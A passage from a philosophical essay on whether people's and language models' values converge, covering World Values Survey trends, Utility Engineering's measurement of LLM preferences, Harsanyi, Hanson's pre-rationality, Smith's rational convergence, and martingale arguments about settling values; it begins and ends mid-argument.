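All three campaigns make both people value the meadow more, so changing in the same direction does not show that people are converging. Where the newspaper does draw them together, the gap would shrink just as fast if it were drawing them towards 0, so their agreement would not be evidence of what the meadow is worth.

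### Values across countries

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether national cultures are becoming more alike. They used the World Values Survey, which questioned representative samples of adults in seven waves between 1981 and 2022. Their analysis covered about 406,000 respondents from the 76 countries that took part in at least two waves, and the 40 questions about values that appeared in every wave. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average for each question, and measured the spread of those averages by their standard deviation. They also measured each country's distance from the global median, averaged over the 40 questions.

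By both measures, countries moved apart. The spread tended to grow for 27 of the 40 values, and *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) puts the overall increase at 28%. The spread grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. The political scientist Christian Welzel calls the tolerant side of such questions "emancipative", because it puts the freedom of individuals above the demands of the group. In the first survey of each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis thought obedience was an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis thought so.

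The survey added countries over time, which could have created a false impression of divergence. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with a fixed set of 33 countries. These countries were further from the median in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but their distance from it did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. Additional models suggested that the divergence had gradually slowed.

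Neighbouring countries may have become more alike in their values. Jackson and Medvedev estimated how strongly geographical distance predicts differences in values, after allowing for wealth, religion, inequality and political rights. The standardized coefficient rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. The first estimate covers only 11 countries, but the estimates for the next two waves were similarly low. However, the coefficient would also rise if the differences in values between neighbours stayed the same while those between distant countries grew. Talhelm cites more direct evidence from Europe, where the values of European Union members converged between 1992 and 2011 but diverged from those of European countries outside the union.

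Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey, gave a more optimistic account of the same data. They map countries on two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to self-expression. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another, while populations that grow richer, better educated and longer-lived become more secular and self-expressive. Inglehart and Baker (2000) had found massive change and lasting differences among 65 societies with Protestant, Catholic, Confucian and other traditions in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*. Inglehart expected societies to follow parallel paths, as Ann's and Bob's valuations do when the newspaper adds the same amount to both.

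Countries' values can also move in the same direction while growing further apart. Canada and Hong Kong both had a GDP per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and $50,000 in 2020. Over that period, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Each score rose by about half, so the gap between them also grew by about half, from 0.20 to 0.30. The ratio of the two scores hardly changed.

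The two accounts disagree about how widespread the common direction is. Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future Is Democratic*, reports that emancipative values are rising in every region, though at different speeds, as younger generations replace older ones. Jackson and Medvedev found them stable across Asia and Africa. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement, because Jackson and Medvedev's regional comparison uses the seven values that diverged most, and these are the values most likely to have changed little in some regions.

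Talhelm suggests that modernization sometimes drives societies with different values further apart, because wealth gives people the means to express values they already hold. In one of Talhelm's examples, the share of people who think children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada. But these opposite changes brought the two places closer together on this question, reducing the gap from 34 points to 5.

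China is a better example. Rice farming required neighbours to cooperate over irrigation, and Talhelm compared each province's history of rice farming with an index of collectivism built from census data, such as how many people live alone. The correlation between the two rose from 0.18 to 0.38 between 1982 and 2020, while GDP per person grew about a hundredfold. Some of that rise could be due to chance, because there are so few provinces. Talhelm also mentions that people may move to places that suit them, which would make regions differ more without changing anybody's values.

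The divergence between countries could also be temporary. If one country follows the same path as another but starts later, the gap between them will first widen and then close. Jackson and Medvedev consider this possibility for Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which may not have been rich long enough to become more secular. New data should help show whether the slowdown has continued. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and is due to finish in 2026, and fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began in December 2025.

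Schooling is one influence that much of the world now shares. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes an analysis by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, people with more education had values significantly closer to those of the United States. Higher education was not associated with values closer to those of China, Russia or India. Muthukrishna attributes this pattern to the Western origins that school systems everywhere still reflect. Someone who thinks Western values are correct could reply that education helps people discover that they are. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so the finding does little to decide between them.

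These surveys cannot show whether values would converge if people were fully informed and had reflected carefully. They record what people think now, and the distance between countries could grow even if most respondents had reflected very little. Each wave also uses a new sample, so the data cannot show whether any one person's values settle. Country averages also don't show much about how far apart individuals are. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement within countries had grown in some and shrunk in others, with no general trend.

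Many of the questions also mix basic values with instrumental ones. A parent may want obedient children because disobedience is dangerous where she lives. As Forethought points out, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Answers from different countries could therefore diverge because people's circumstances or beliefs had diverged, even if their basic values had not.

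### Preferences of language models

Researchers have also measured whether preferences become more alike among large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assembled descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". By repeating questions and swapping the order of the options, the researchers estimated how often each model would choose one outcome over another. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, assuming that its utility for an outcome x varies from answer to answer around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

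P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a difference of 1 into 0.84.

To compare two models with utilities U and V, Mazeika and colleagues calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity = (sum over x of U(x) × V(x)) / √((sum over x of U(x)²) × (sum over x of V(x)²))

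This equals 1 if the two utility lists differ only in their unit, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The similarity between models rose substantially with their scores, and this held across model families. The spread of utilities among models with similar scores also fell as scores rose.

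Two people can have a high similarity score and still make opposite choices. In the original bypass example, Ann's utilities for success, failure and no bypass were 10, −5 and 0, and Bob's were 4, −8 and 0. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, yet at a shared credence of 0.5 Ann votes for the bypass and Bob votes against it. The measure also depends on which outcome is assigned a utility of 0. If we shift both scales so that a failed bypass is 0, the similarity rises to 0.96, although their preferences have not changed.

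Some of the rise in similarity might come from better measurement. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models give more consistent answers. For the largest models, the probability of a preference cycle (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) was below 1%. Less consistent answers produce noisier utilities, which makes two models look less alike than they are. Suppose the true correlation between two models' utilities is 0.8. If independent noise falls from half of the variation in each model's measured utilities to 5%, the measured correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.76, even though the underlying preferences are no closer.

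Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the convergence is real and that it happens because developers train models on overlapping text. If so, the text is a shared influence, and agreement among 23 models may be little better as evidence about value than agreement among ten villagers who all had the same schoolteacher. Some of the preferences they found also make it hard to see the models as discovering what is good. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

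That last result may depend on how the researchers asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o about the value of lives in different countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, the model ranked some nationalities above others, but on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it consistently valued them equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models say that they had no preference or that it depended, and between 48% and 100% of answers about stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model. If two models are indifferent between a pair of outcomes, forcing them to choose may reveal only which words they associate with approval. Models that learned from the same text could easily share those associations.

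Elicited preferences are more stable in other respects. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found persists under rephrasing, irrelevant extra text and translation into seven languages. But a model can give the same answer to every version of a forced-choice question and still not act on that answer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial differences between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal.

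The evidence on whether models act on their fitted utilities is mixed. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether the fitted utilities also work as incentives. In 8,400 blind comparisons of quality, work associated with outcomes that a model valued highly had no clear advantage over work associated with outcomes it valued less, even though the two sets of outcomes had very different fitted utilities.

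*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined models' choices among realistic tasks and found that the models differed when they could act freely. It cites a similar result for economic decisions, where every model tested was risk-averse, but some much more than others. Differences between current models do not rule out a trend towards similarity, but they suggest that similar questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how similarly models will act.

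Even a confirmed trend would not show that reflection makes values converge. More capable models know more, but Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers, not considered judgements. A better test would be to train models on text from traditions that had little contact with one another, then ask them to examine their preferences at length. If their preferences became more alike as they reflected, overlapping text would be a less likely explanation, but other things the traditions had in common, including human nature, might still explain it.

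## Whether a common origin or reason could give people the same basic values

Aumann's theorem requires a common prior, so that people's credences differ only because they have learned different things. The counterpart for values would be a ranking of outcomes that everybody shares, so that people's preferences differ only because their circumstances differ. Some economists have argued that people already share such a ranking, and some philosophers have argued that people would reach one by reasoning, wherever they started.

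### One ranking behind different tastes

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the game theorist John Harsanyi proposed a way to compare how well off different people are. He combined each person's objective position with her personal attitudes and called the pair an extended alternative. Living beside the meadow with Bob's love of wild places is one extended alternative, and living above a café with Ann's love of company is another. Anyone can ask which she would prefer, so people have extended preferences as well as ordinary ones.

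Such comparisons rely on what Harsanyi called the similarity postulate, the assumption that other people's basic psychological reactions are much like our own once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody can observe another person's feelings. Harsanyi thought we make the same assumption when we believe other people have feelings at all.

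He also argued that everyone has the same extended preferences. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Every difference between people's preferences has a cause, such as their upbringing. Let φ be a complete list of the causes that act on a person.
2. The laws of psychology are the same for everyone, so anyone with the same φ has the same preferences. A single function, U(x; φ), therefore describes everybody's preferences over outcomes x.
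3. We can describe outcomes so fully that they include these causes. People then rank not just "a glass of wine" but "a glass of wine for someone with a trained palate".
4. Nothing is left that could make two people rank these outcomes differently, so they must all rank them in the same way.

Broome accepts that there is a universal function but denies that it gives a universal ranking. His example is a person whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. If c is the amount of comfort, e the amount of excitement and t the person's age, this function represents the preferences:

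U(c, e; t) = (t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e

Dividing by t/100 gives a second function, which ranks lives in the same order at any given age:

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) × log e

| Age and life | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Age 40, comfort 60 and excitement 40 | 3.85 | 9.63 |
| Age 40, comfort 40 and excitement 60 | 3.93 | 9.83 |
| Age 60, comfort 60 and excitement 40 | 3.93 | 6.55 |
| Age 60, comfort 40 and excitement 60 | 3.85 | 6.42 |

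Both functions assign the exciting life a higher value than the comfortable life at 40, and a lower value at 60. But U assigns the comfortable life a higher value at 60 than at 40, while V assigns it a lower one. We can't infer from either function whether this person would rather be 40 or 60, because age appears in them only as a cause of preferences, not as something the person ranks. Harsanyi's universal function likewise contains a separate ranking for each set of causes. Adding the causes to the description of the outcomes does not merge these rankings, because whoever ranks the outcomes still has a φ of her own.

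Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He knows that as an adviser he would not care about knowledge in the same way, but he cares about it now. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference.

The comparison with a common prior fails here. If Ann and Bob have a common prior and he tells her what he has seen, she acquires his evidence and should change her credence accordingly. If he tells her about his childhood, she learns why he loves the meadow, but that childhood has not shaped her. They can agree about what a person with any given upbringing would want, which is a matter of psychology, and still want different things themselves.

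Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi's work that does not depend on causes. If Ann took on all of Bob's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would be left, so his life would be exactly as good for her as it is for him. The same is true of anyone else, so if people always prefer what would be better for them, they must all have the same extended preferences. Broome denies that people always prefer what would be better for them, even when they are rational and well informed. He thinks some lives are objectively better than others but doubts that any scale ranks every pair, so two people can reasonably weigh knowledge and luxury differently. Someone who believes in a complete scale could resist this objection, but she would then be relying on objective utility, not on people's common psychology.

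Theories that equate well-being with getting what one prefers make it hard to compare one person's well-being with another's. In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2018) doubt that extended preferences can rescue these theories, though they find them less problematic than others have supposed.

In his paper on substantive goods, Harsanyi makes a weaker claim about ordinary preferences that seems more plausible. He thinks people have much the same basic desires, including those for health, friendship, knowledge and worthwhile accomplishments, but in different strengths. Even with full information, they often have different priorities, such as between work and family. Similarly, Ann and Bob both want safe roads and a meadow, but they vote differently because they weigh the two differently.

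### Stable tastes and different prices

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes do not "differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. In their view, when people behave differently, economists should look for differences in their incomes or the prices they face, including prices that are not listed anywhere.

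Their main example is music. People want the appreciation of music rather than concerts as such, and they produce it from their own time and skill. Listening builds skill, so a practised listener needs less time to get the same appreciation. She therefore consumes more of it, although her underlying taste has not changed.

To apply this to the meadow, suppose that Ann and Bob have the same utility function for the enjoyment of nature, but Bob learned to identify plants as a boy. He needs only 15 minutes in the meadow to get a unit of enjoyment, while Ann needs an hour, so he will choose to have more units than she does. If Ann took a course in botany, the difference might disappear.

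Stigler and Becker present this as a hypothesis that economists should judge by how much it explains, and acknowledge that nobody can prove it directly. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment built on their framework, which found considerable differences between people in attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. A defender of the hypothesis could attribute those differences to the participants' different histories, and it is hard to see what experiment would rule this out. If Bob votes to save a meadow he will never visit again, a defender could even say that he is more skilled than Ann at getting satisfaction from knowing it exists. Used this way, the hypothesis fits any difference in values. It is a useful reminder to check for differences in skill and cost before concluding that people want different things, but it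 gives little reason to think that such differences will always be the explanation.

### Priors and values that people got by accident

A different argument for common priors, made in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006), is that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

Standard models treat everybody's prior as common knowledge, so they leave no room for uncertainty about which priors people might have had. Hanson adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which a person does not yet know which priors she and others will receive. Her credences at that stage, which cover both the world and the possible priors, are her pre-prior. If qᵢ is person i's pre-prior and p₁, p₂ and so on are the priors that nature hands out, Hanson requires that for any event E:

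qᵢ(E given that the priors are p₁, p₂, …) = pᵢ(E)

Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. According to *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a commentary on the paper, it means that a person should treat the details of her own creation like an update. The condition concerns only how each person's prior fits with her own pre-prior, so people's pre-priors may differ.

Suppose that chance decides which of two sisters, Ann or Dora, inherits a gene for optimism. The sister who inherits it will have a prior of 0.7 that the bypass would work, and the other will have a prior of 0.3. Before the gene is inherited, Ann's pre-prior that the bypass would work is 0.5.

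| Who inherits optimism | Ann's prior | Dora's prior | Ann's pre-prior, given this inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Dora | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Ann's pre-prior is the same in both rows because the sisters' genes are unrelated to road accidents. Pre-rationality requires this pre-prior to equal her prior in each row, which is impossible because her prior is 0.7 in one row and 0.3 in the other. Pre-rationality can hold only if the optimist and the pessimist would have the same prior.

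To keep her 0.7, Ann would have to believe that she had a 70% chance of inheriting optimism if the bypass would work and a 30% chance if it would not. The rules of genetic inheritance give her no reason to think so. Two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite face the same problem. Hanson shows that each must think their own prior is better correlated with the size of the universe than the other's.

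One can dispute whether a rational person must satisfy pre-rationality, since nobody was ever at the earlier stage. But if she must, we can ask whether the same argument works for values. When Ann and Bob were babies, a coin toss decided which of them would grow up on the farm beside the meadow. Whoever did would come to value the meadow's survival at 8, and the other would value it at 2. Bob got the farm. When they learn about the coin toss, must either of them change that value?

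The sisters' case led to a contradiction because the bypass's prospects don't depend on who inherits optimism. The corresponding premise here is that the meadow's worth doesn't depend on who grows up on the farm, which is true if values are estimates of objective utility. In that case, if growing up on the farm gave Bob no better evidence of that utility, he cannot justify an estimate of 8 while accepting that the coin could have given him an estimate of 2.

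If the question is instead how much the meadow is worth by Bob's own standards, the premise is false. The meadow is worth 8 to him because he grew up on the farm, and it would otherwise have been worth 2. Someone who knew how the coin landed could predict both numbers, so the counterpart of Hanson's condition holds even though Ann and Bob have different values.

Bob might also want the meadow to survive for its own sake, whether or not he wants it to, and without treating this desire as an estimate of anything. He can then accept that a different toss would have made him care less, and be glad that the toss went as it did. He need not think the other Bob would have been mistaken. Hanson's argument depends on a truth that stays fixed while people swap attitudes. Beliefs are attempts to match such a truth, but basic values may not be.

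Learning about the coin could still change Bob's values. He may have thought he loved the meadow because he had seen something in it Ann had missed, or he may dislike being guided by an accident. But this dislike is itself one of his values, and someone else could lack it without being inconsistent.

### Whether rational deliberation removes the starting point

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that all fully rational people would want the same things. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, quotes Smith's claim that what a person would end up wanting "in no way depends on what my actual desires are to begin with". Full rationality would then overcome differences between people's initial desires, much as evidence overcomes differences between priors.

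Smith's conditions for full rationality build on those of the philosopher Bernard Williams. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes finding means to her ends, using her imagination and, most importantly for Smith, trying to make her desires more coherent and unified. Smith does not require her to want anything in particular, since that would guarantee convergence by definition.

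As people acquire true beliefs, their instrumental values converge, and Hubin thinks that true beliefs can sometimes change basic values too. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake may try to lose this desire after learning how much the sports frighten their family. But the discovery has this effect only because the person already cares about their family's feelings.

Making desires coherent can lead people to converge when they start from similar desires. In one of Hubin's examples, two people each want their own friends to flourish and do not care about strangers. When they can find no relevant difference between friends and strangers, both come to want everyone to flourish. Hubin sees no reason to expect convergence between two people who start from opposite desires, one wanting others to flourish for its own sake and the other wanting them to suffer. Both can make their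 desires perfectly coherent without coming to agree. Deliberation might even turn a small disagreement into a large one. Two people who disagree slightly about how progressive income tax should be could end up as a radical egalitarian and a supporter of laissez-faire.

There may also be several equally good ways to make the same desires coherent. If someone values a friend's flourishing at 10 and a stranger's at 0 and decides that the two should count equally, she could raise the stranger to 10, lower the friend to 0, or set both to any number in between. Two people who start with the same desires could therefore deliberate without error and end up wanting different things.

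Evidence does more than coherence to bring people into agreement because it comes from outside them. Each good month of the bypass trial multiplied both Ann's and Bob's odds by four, whatever their priors were. Coherence constrains only how one person's desires fit together, so it gives two people no shared values to converge on.

In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, the philosopher David Sobel (1999) questions what kind of agreement Smith has in mind. If two people each want the larger slice of cake for themselves, they have the same desire in Smith's sense, but they could still end up fighting over the cake.

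Smith also allows that rational people may differ in their tastes. He prefers beer and someone else prefers wine, but he treats these preferences as part of each person's circumstances, so both can agree that a person who likes wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Harsanyi similarly includes differences in taste in the description of what people rank. This approach works well for preferences about drinks.

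It works less well for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he liked it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Sobel points out that full convergence would require rational people to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to share the same ideals. Some people treat even dressing fashionably as an ideal. If Ann thinks that caring about the meadow is a taste and Bob thinks it is an ideal, they will disagree about what Bob should want if he stopped caring about it.

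Smith supports his optimism by observing that moral argument has often produced agreement, including on questions that once seemed deadlocked. Sobel replies that many of those arguments contained errors of fact or logic, relied on religious authority or addressed people in no position to object. Others succeeded among people who already shared a moral education and vocabulary. The agreement would support Smith only if it arose between radically different cultures and did so because the arguments were good. Sobel's objection seems right, because force and shared upbringing could have produced the same agreement even if reason did not tend to unite people.

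Hubin adds that if human values did converge, our common humanity might explain it better than our rationality. Smith could not accept this explanation, because his claim covers every possible rational being. But the explanation would not matter for a plan meant to serve everybody alive, as long as the convergence was real.

### Realism, antirealism and free parameters

In their Forethought essay on convergence, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill doubt that people would converge on an accurate view of the good and act on it, even in reasonably good conditions. Their main argument is a dilemma between moral realism and antirealism, the view that there are no objective moral facts.

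If realism is true, they think people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but that the correct view would probably strike most people as strange. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people to act on them, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, they may learn the truth and carry on as before, like someone who accepts that she ought to give to charity but doesn't.

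If antirealism is true, there is no correct moral view that could lead people to the same values. An antirealist might still say that what is good is whatever people would want after an ideal process of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask who decides what counts as ideal. Claiming that one process is objectively correct would conflict with the doubts about objective correctness that lead people to antirealism. If each person chooses her own process, people may end up with different values.

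They call the questions that such a process would leave open "free parameters". Some concern values themselves. Even two people who think only pleasure and pain matter would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. People with broader views also have to decide which other goods matter, how to trade them off and how quickly additional amounts of each lose value.

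People may also differ in how they reflect on their values. They may resolve conflicts among their preferences in different ways, and some may not care about consistency at all. They may weigh intuition and simplicity differently, find different arguments persuasive, and set different limits on how far reflection can move them from their present values.

These differences matter even if reflection removes the influence of the starting point. Suppose that Ann values the meadow at 2 and Bob values it at 8. Each year, Ann's way of reflecting moves her valuation halfway to 4, and Bob's moves his halfway to 9. After ten years, each valuation is within 0.01 of where it would have been from any other starting point between 0 and 10. But the two valuations are still about 5 apart, because Ann and Bob reflect in different ways. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to let each person run vast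 numbers of simulated reflections, but running more of them would not close a gap of this kind.

The argument is strongest against exact agreement. If two people face 20 independent questions and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they have a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20. With 100 questions, the chance is about 0.003%. But answers to such questions are probably correlated, and people can come closer without agreeing exactly. Moorhouse and MacAskill demand so much agreement because they think that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small differences in values could lose much of it. Much rougher agreement would be enough for a decision about a bypass.

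Those who expect convergence need to explain why people would reach the same values from many starting points and through many ways of reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention two possible explanations. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for its rivals, or good experiences might incline people to believe that they are good. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an early, openly speculative draft of a similar argument, develops the second. On this view, anyone who has certain experiences sees that they are good. If she also wants to do what is right, she will see that she should bring about more of them, no matter who has them.

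This seems to be the best reply available, because it would provide the shared evidence that coherence does not. It would also answer Harman, because if the badness of pain is part of what pain is like, then being in pain is evidence of its badness that does not depend on upbringing. Agreement among humans fits this reply, but it also fits the antirealist explanation that almost everyone dislikes pain because human nervous systems are similar. Agreement with beings of a very different origin would be better evidence for the reply.

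Even if the reply is right, people have to try the relevant experiences, and according to the draft, they could miss most of what is valuable if they don't explore enough. They also have to care about good experiences in other people's lives, not only their own. And the reply covers only the value of experiences. Bob wants the meadow to survive whether or not anyone walks in it, and no experience of the meadow could show Ann that it matters when nobody is there.

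## Whether a person who trusts each change of values will settle

One person's values may also change many times over a long life. Suppose that Ann approves of every change in hers. Whether she eventually settles depends on what her approval means. If it means that her present values always equal the values she expects to have later, a theorem about martingales implies that she will settle, provided that her values stay within fixed limits. If it means only that she is glad of each change, she may never settle.

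### Trusting later opinions

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a reflection principle for beliefs. If P₁ gives a person's credences today and P₂ gives her credences at some later time, then for any proposition A:

P₁(A given that P₂(A) = x) = x

If Ann is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident today, because she will know more tomorrow. Likewise, if she thinks she is equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow, she should be 65% confident today. Pettigrew explains that the principle follows from the rules of probability for anyone who is certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns.

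The reflection principle fails when people expect to become worse judges. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows from experience that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space, but he should not believe it now. Van Fraassen (1995) observes that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his judgement. According to Spohn (2023), it is now well known that the principle holds only under restrictions.

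### Trusting later desires

Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, discusses two counterparts for desire. If D₁(A) and D₂(A) are the strengths of a person's desire for A now and later, the first is:

D₁(A given that D₂(A) = x) = x

The second comes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who proposed in 2008 that present desires should equal expected later ones:

D₁(A) = expected value of D₂(A)

Schwarz considers these principles for changes of desire that respond to evidence, which differ from foreseen changes of taste, such as Aneri's growing attachment to conformity if she joins the police.

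Schwarz accepts the first principle but rejects the second, even for changes that respond to evidence. In his counterexample, Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. A ticket would give her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without one, she would still have a 0.01% chance because of an administrative error. She sensibly buys a ticket. Later she forgets whether she bought one, and then learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, because she would then have an extra dollar. So she rationally does something that she is certain she will later hope she didn't do.

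The second principle fails by a wide margin. Mary now values not buying at 0.0001 × $1,000 = $0.10. But she is confident that she will buy, so she thinks she has about an even chance of winning, and if she wins, she will value not having bought at $1,000. Her expectation of that later value is about $500.

The mismatch arises because Mary's chance of winning depends on what she does. We can remove it by calculating her expectation supposing that she doesn't buy. She then has only a 0.0001 chance of learning that she won, so her expected later value for not buying is $0.10, the same as her present value.

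### Pettigrew's theorem and three people who foresee a change

Pettigrew's theorem uses suppositions in this way. It treats a person's utilities as her estimates of objective utility, and it assumes that she satisfies the reflection principle and the Independence Principle, which separates her credences about the world from her credences about value. Let V(a) be her present expected utility for an act a, and let Vᵢ(a) be the expected utility she will assign to it if her later credences are Pᵢ. Then:

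V(a) = sum over i of P(her later credences will be Pᵢ, supposing that she does a) × Vᵢ(a)

To prove this, Pettigrew writes V(a) as an average of objective utilities, weighted by her joint credences about the state of the world and the true utility function. By the reflection principle, each of these credences equals the average of the credences she may have later. Grouping the terms by later self turns the sum into the average of her later evaluations.

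Effie, who is 20, is deciding whether to join the army. Being a soldier has an objective utility of either 9 or 1, and she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, so enlisting is worth 5 to her. She knows that by 30 she will be 90% confident of one or the other, and she thinks both directions equally likely whether or not she enlists. Enlisting will then be worth either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 to her. The average is 5, the same as its worth to her now, so Effie doesn't have to choose between her present values and her expected later ones.

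Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He favours this now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If values are beliefs about the good, he expects to become less confident that giving to charity is better. His present credence therefore differs from the one he expects to have later, which violates the reflection principle. Pettigrew thinks this is permissible because Fernando regards the coming change as irrational, like the effect of the mushrooms. A weaker principle applies only when a person knows that her later credences will be rational and that she will reach them by a rational process, so it does not apply to Fernando. On this view he should follow his present values and sign.

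Fernando's partner, Franklin, violates even the weaker principle. He prefers health charities to educational ones and knows that by retirement he will have the opposite preference. Unlike Fernando, he considers both preferences, and the change between them, reasonable. Pettigrew compares him to someone whose evidence about a stock market crash permits any credence from 0.44 to 0.47, and who drifts from 0.45 to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything. The later credence is as rational as the earlier one but no better informed, so there is no reason to adopt it in advance. Someone who thinks that each body of evidence permits only one credence would deny that such a drift can be rational, but the view that only one preference between health and educational charities is reasonable is harder to defend.

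How far a person should defer to her later opinion depends on how well it indicates the truth. Pettigrew borrows an example in which ten people with the same evidence judge a series of hypotheses. Each time, nine are right and one is wrong, and nobody can tell in advance who will be wrong. So each person is 90% confident of her own answer. If she then learns that another of the ten, picked at random, disagrees with her, her credence should fall to 50%. If that person agrees, it should rise to 100%, because she must be in the majority. Pettigrew points out that the other nine could be her own future selves. She should then take a later self's opinion into account without simply adopting it.

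The rules of probability guarantee a weaker condition than the reflection principle, which is that a person's present credence must equal her expectation of the credence she would have after learning her later opinion and taking account of it. In the example, there is an 80% chance that the other member agrees, so this expectation is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. But the later opinions themselves need not form a martingale.

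Pettigrew rejects the objective-utility view that the theorem relies on. He accepts that some things are objectively better than others, for example that a scratched finger is better than the destruction of the world. But he finds it implausible that there is also a fact about exactly how much better it is to study particle physics than to play in a band.

### Why a trusting person settles

Suppose that Ann is like Effie at every point in her life. Whatever has happened so far, the value she places on the meadow equals her expectation of the next value she will place on it, so her value is a martingale. Suppose also that it always stays between 0 and 10. By Doob's theorem, which is also why the likelihood ratio between two priors converges, her value then converges to a limit with probability 1.

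The betting argument given for that ratio also limits how often her valuation can swing. Suppose a gambler buys a share priced at Ann's valuation whenever it falls to 4 or below, and sells when it next reaches 6 or above. He earns at least 2 on each completed rise, and can lose at most 4 on a final purchase that never recovers. Since he can't expect a profit, Ann should expect no more than two such rises however long she lives. The same reasoning applies to every pair of levels, so any swings that continue forever must shrink to nothing.

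Large changes of any kind must also become rare. If Ann starts at 5, the identity that limits a Bayesian's movements implies that the squared changes in her valuation have an expected sum of at most 25. She should therefore expect at most 25 changes of a whole point or more, even if she lived forever.

The theorem applies to any bounded quantity that a person never expects to rise or fall on balance, so it can apply to values even if they aren't beliefs about the good. But it uses Ann's own probabilities, as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does. If she is wrong that her values have no foreseeable drift, she may also be wrong to be certain that they will settle.

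### Where she settles: Pólya's urn

People whose values each settle need not settle on the same values. The standard illustration is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever.

Suppose that Ann and her sister Dora each start out caring equally about company and solitude. Each sister's values are represented by an urn that starts with one red ball for company and one black ball for solitude. Each evening, she chooses company or solitude at random, with probabilities equal to the shares of red and black balls in her urn. An evening in company adds a red ball, and an evening alone adds a black one. After one evening, the share of red balls is either 2/3 or 1/3. If it is 2/3, the next evening takes it to 3/4 with probability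 2/3 or to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so its expected value is still 2/3. The share is a martingale, so a sister who knows how the process works never expects her values to move in a particular direction.

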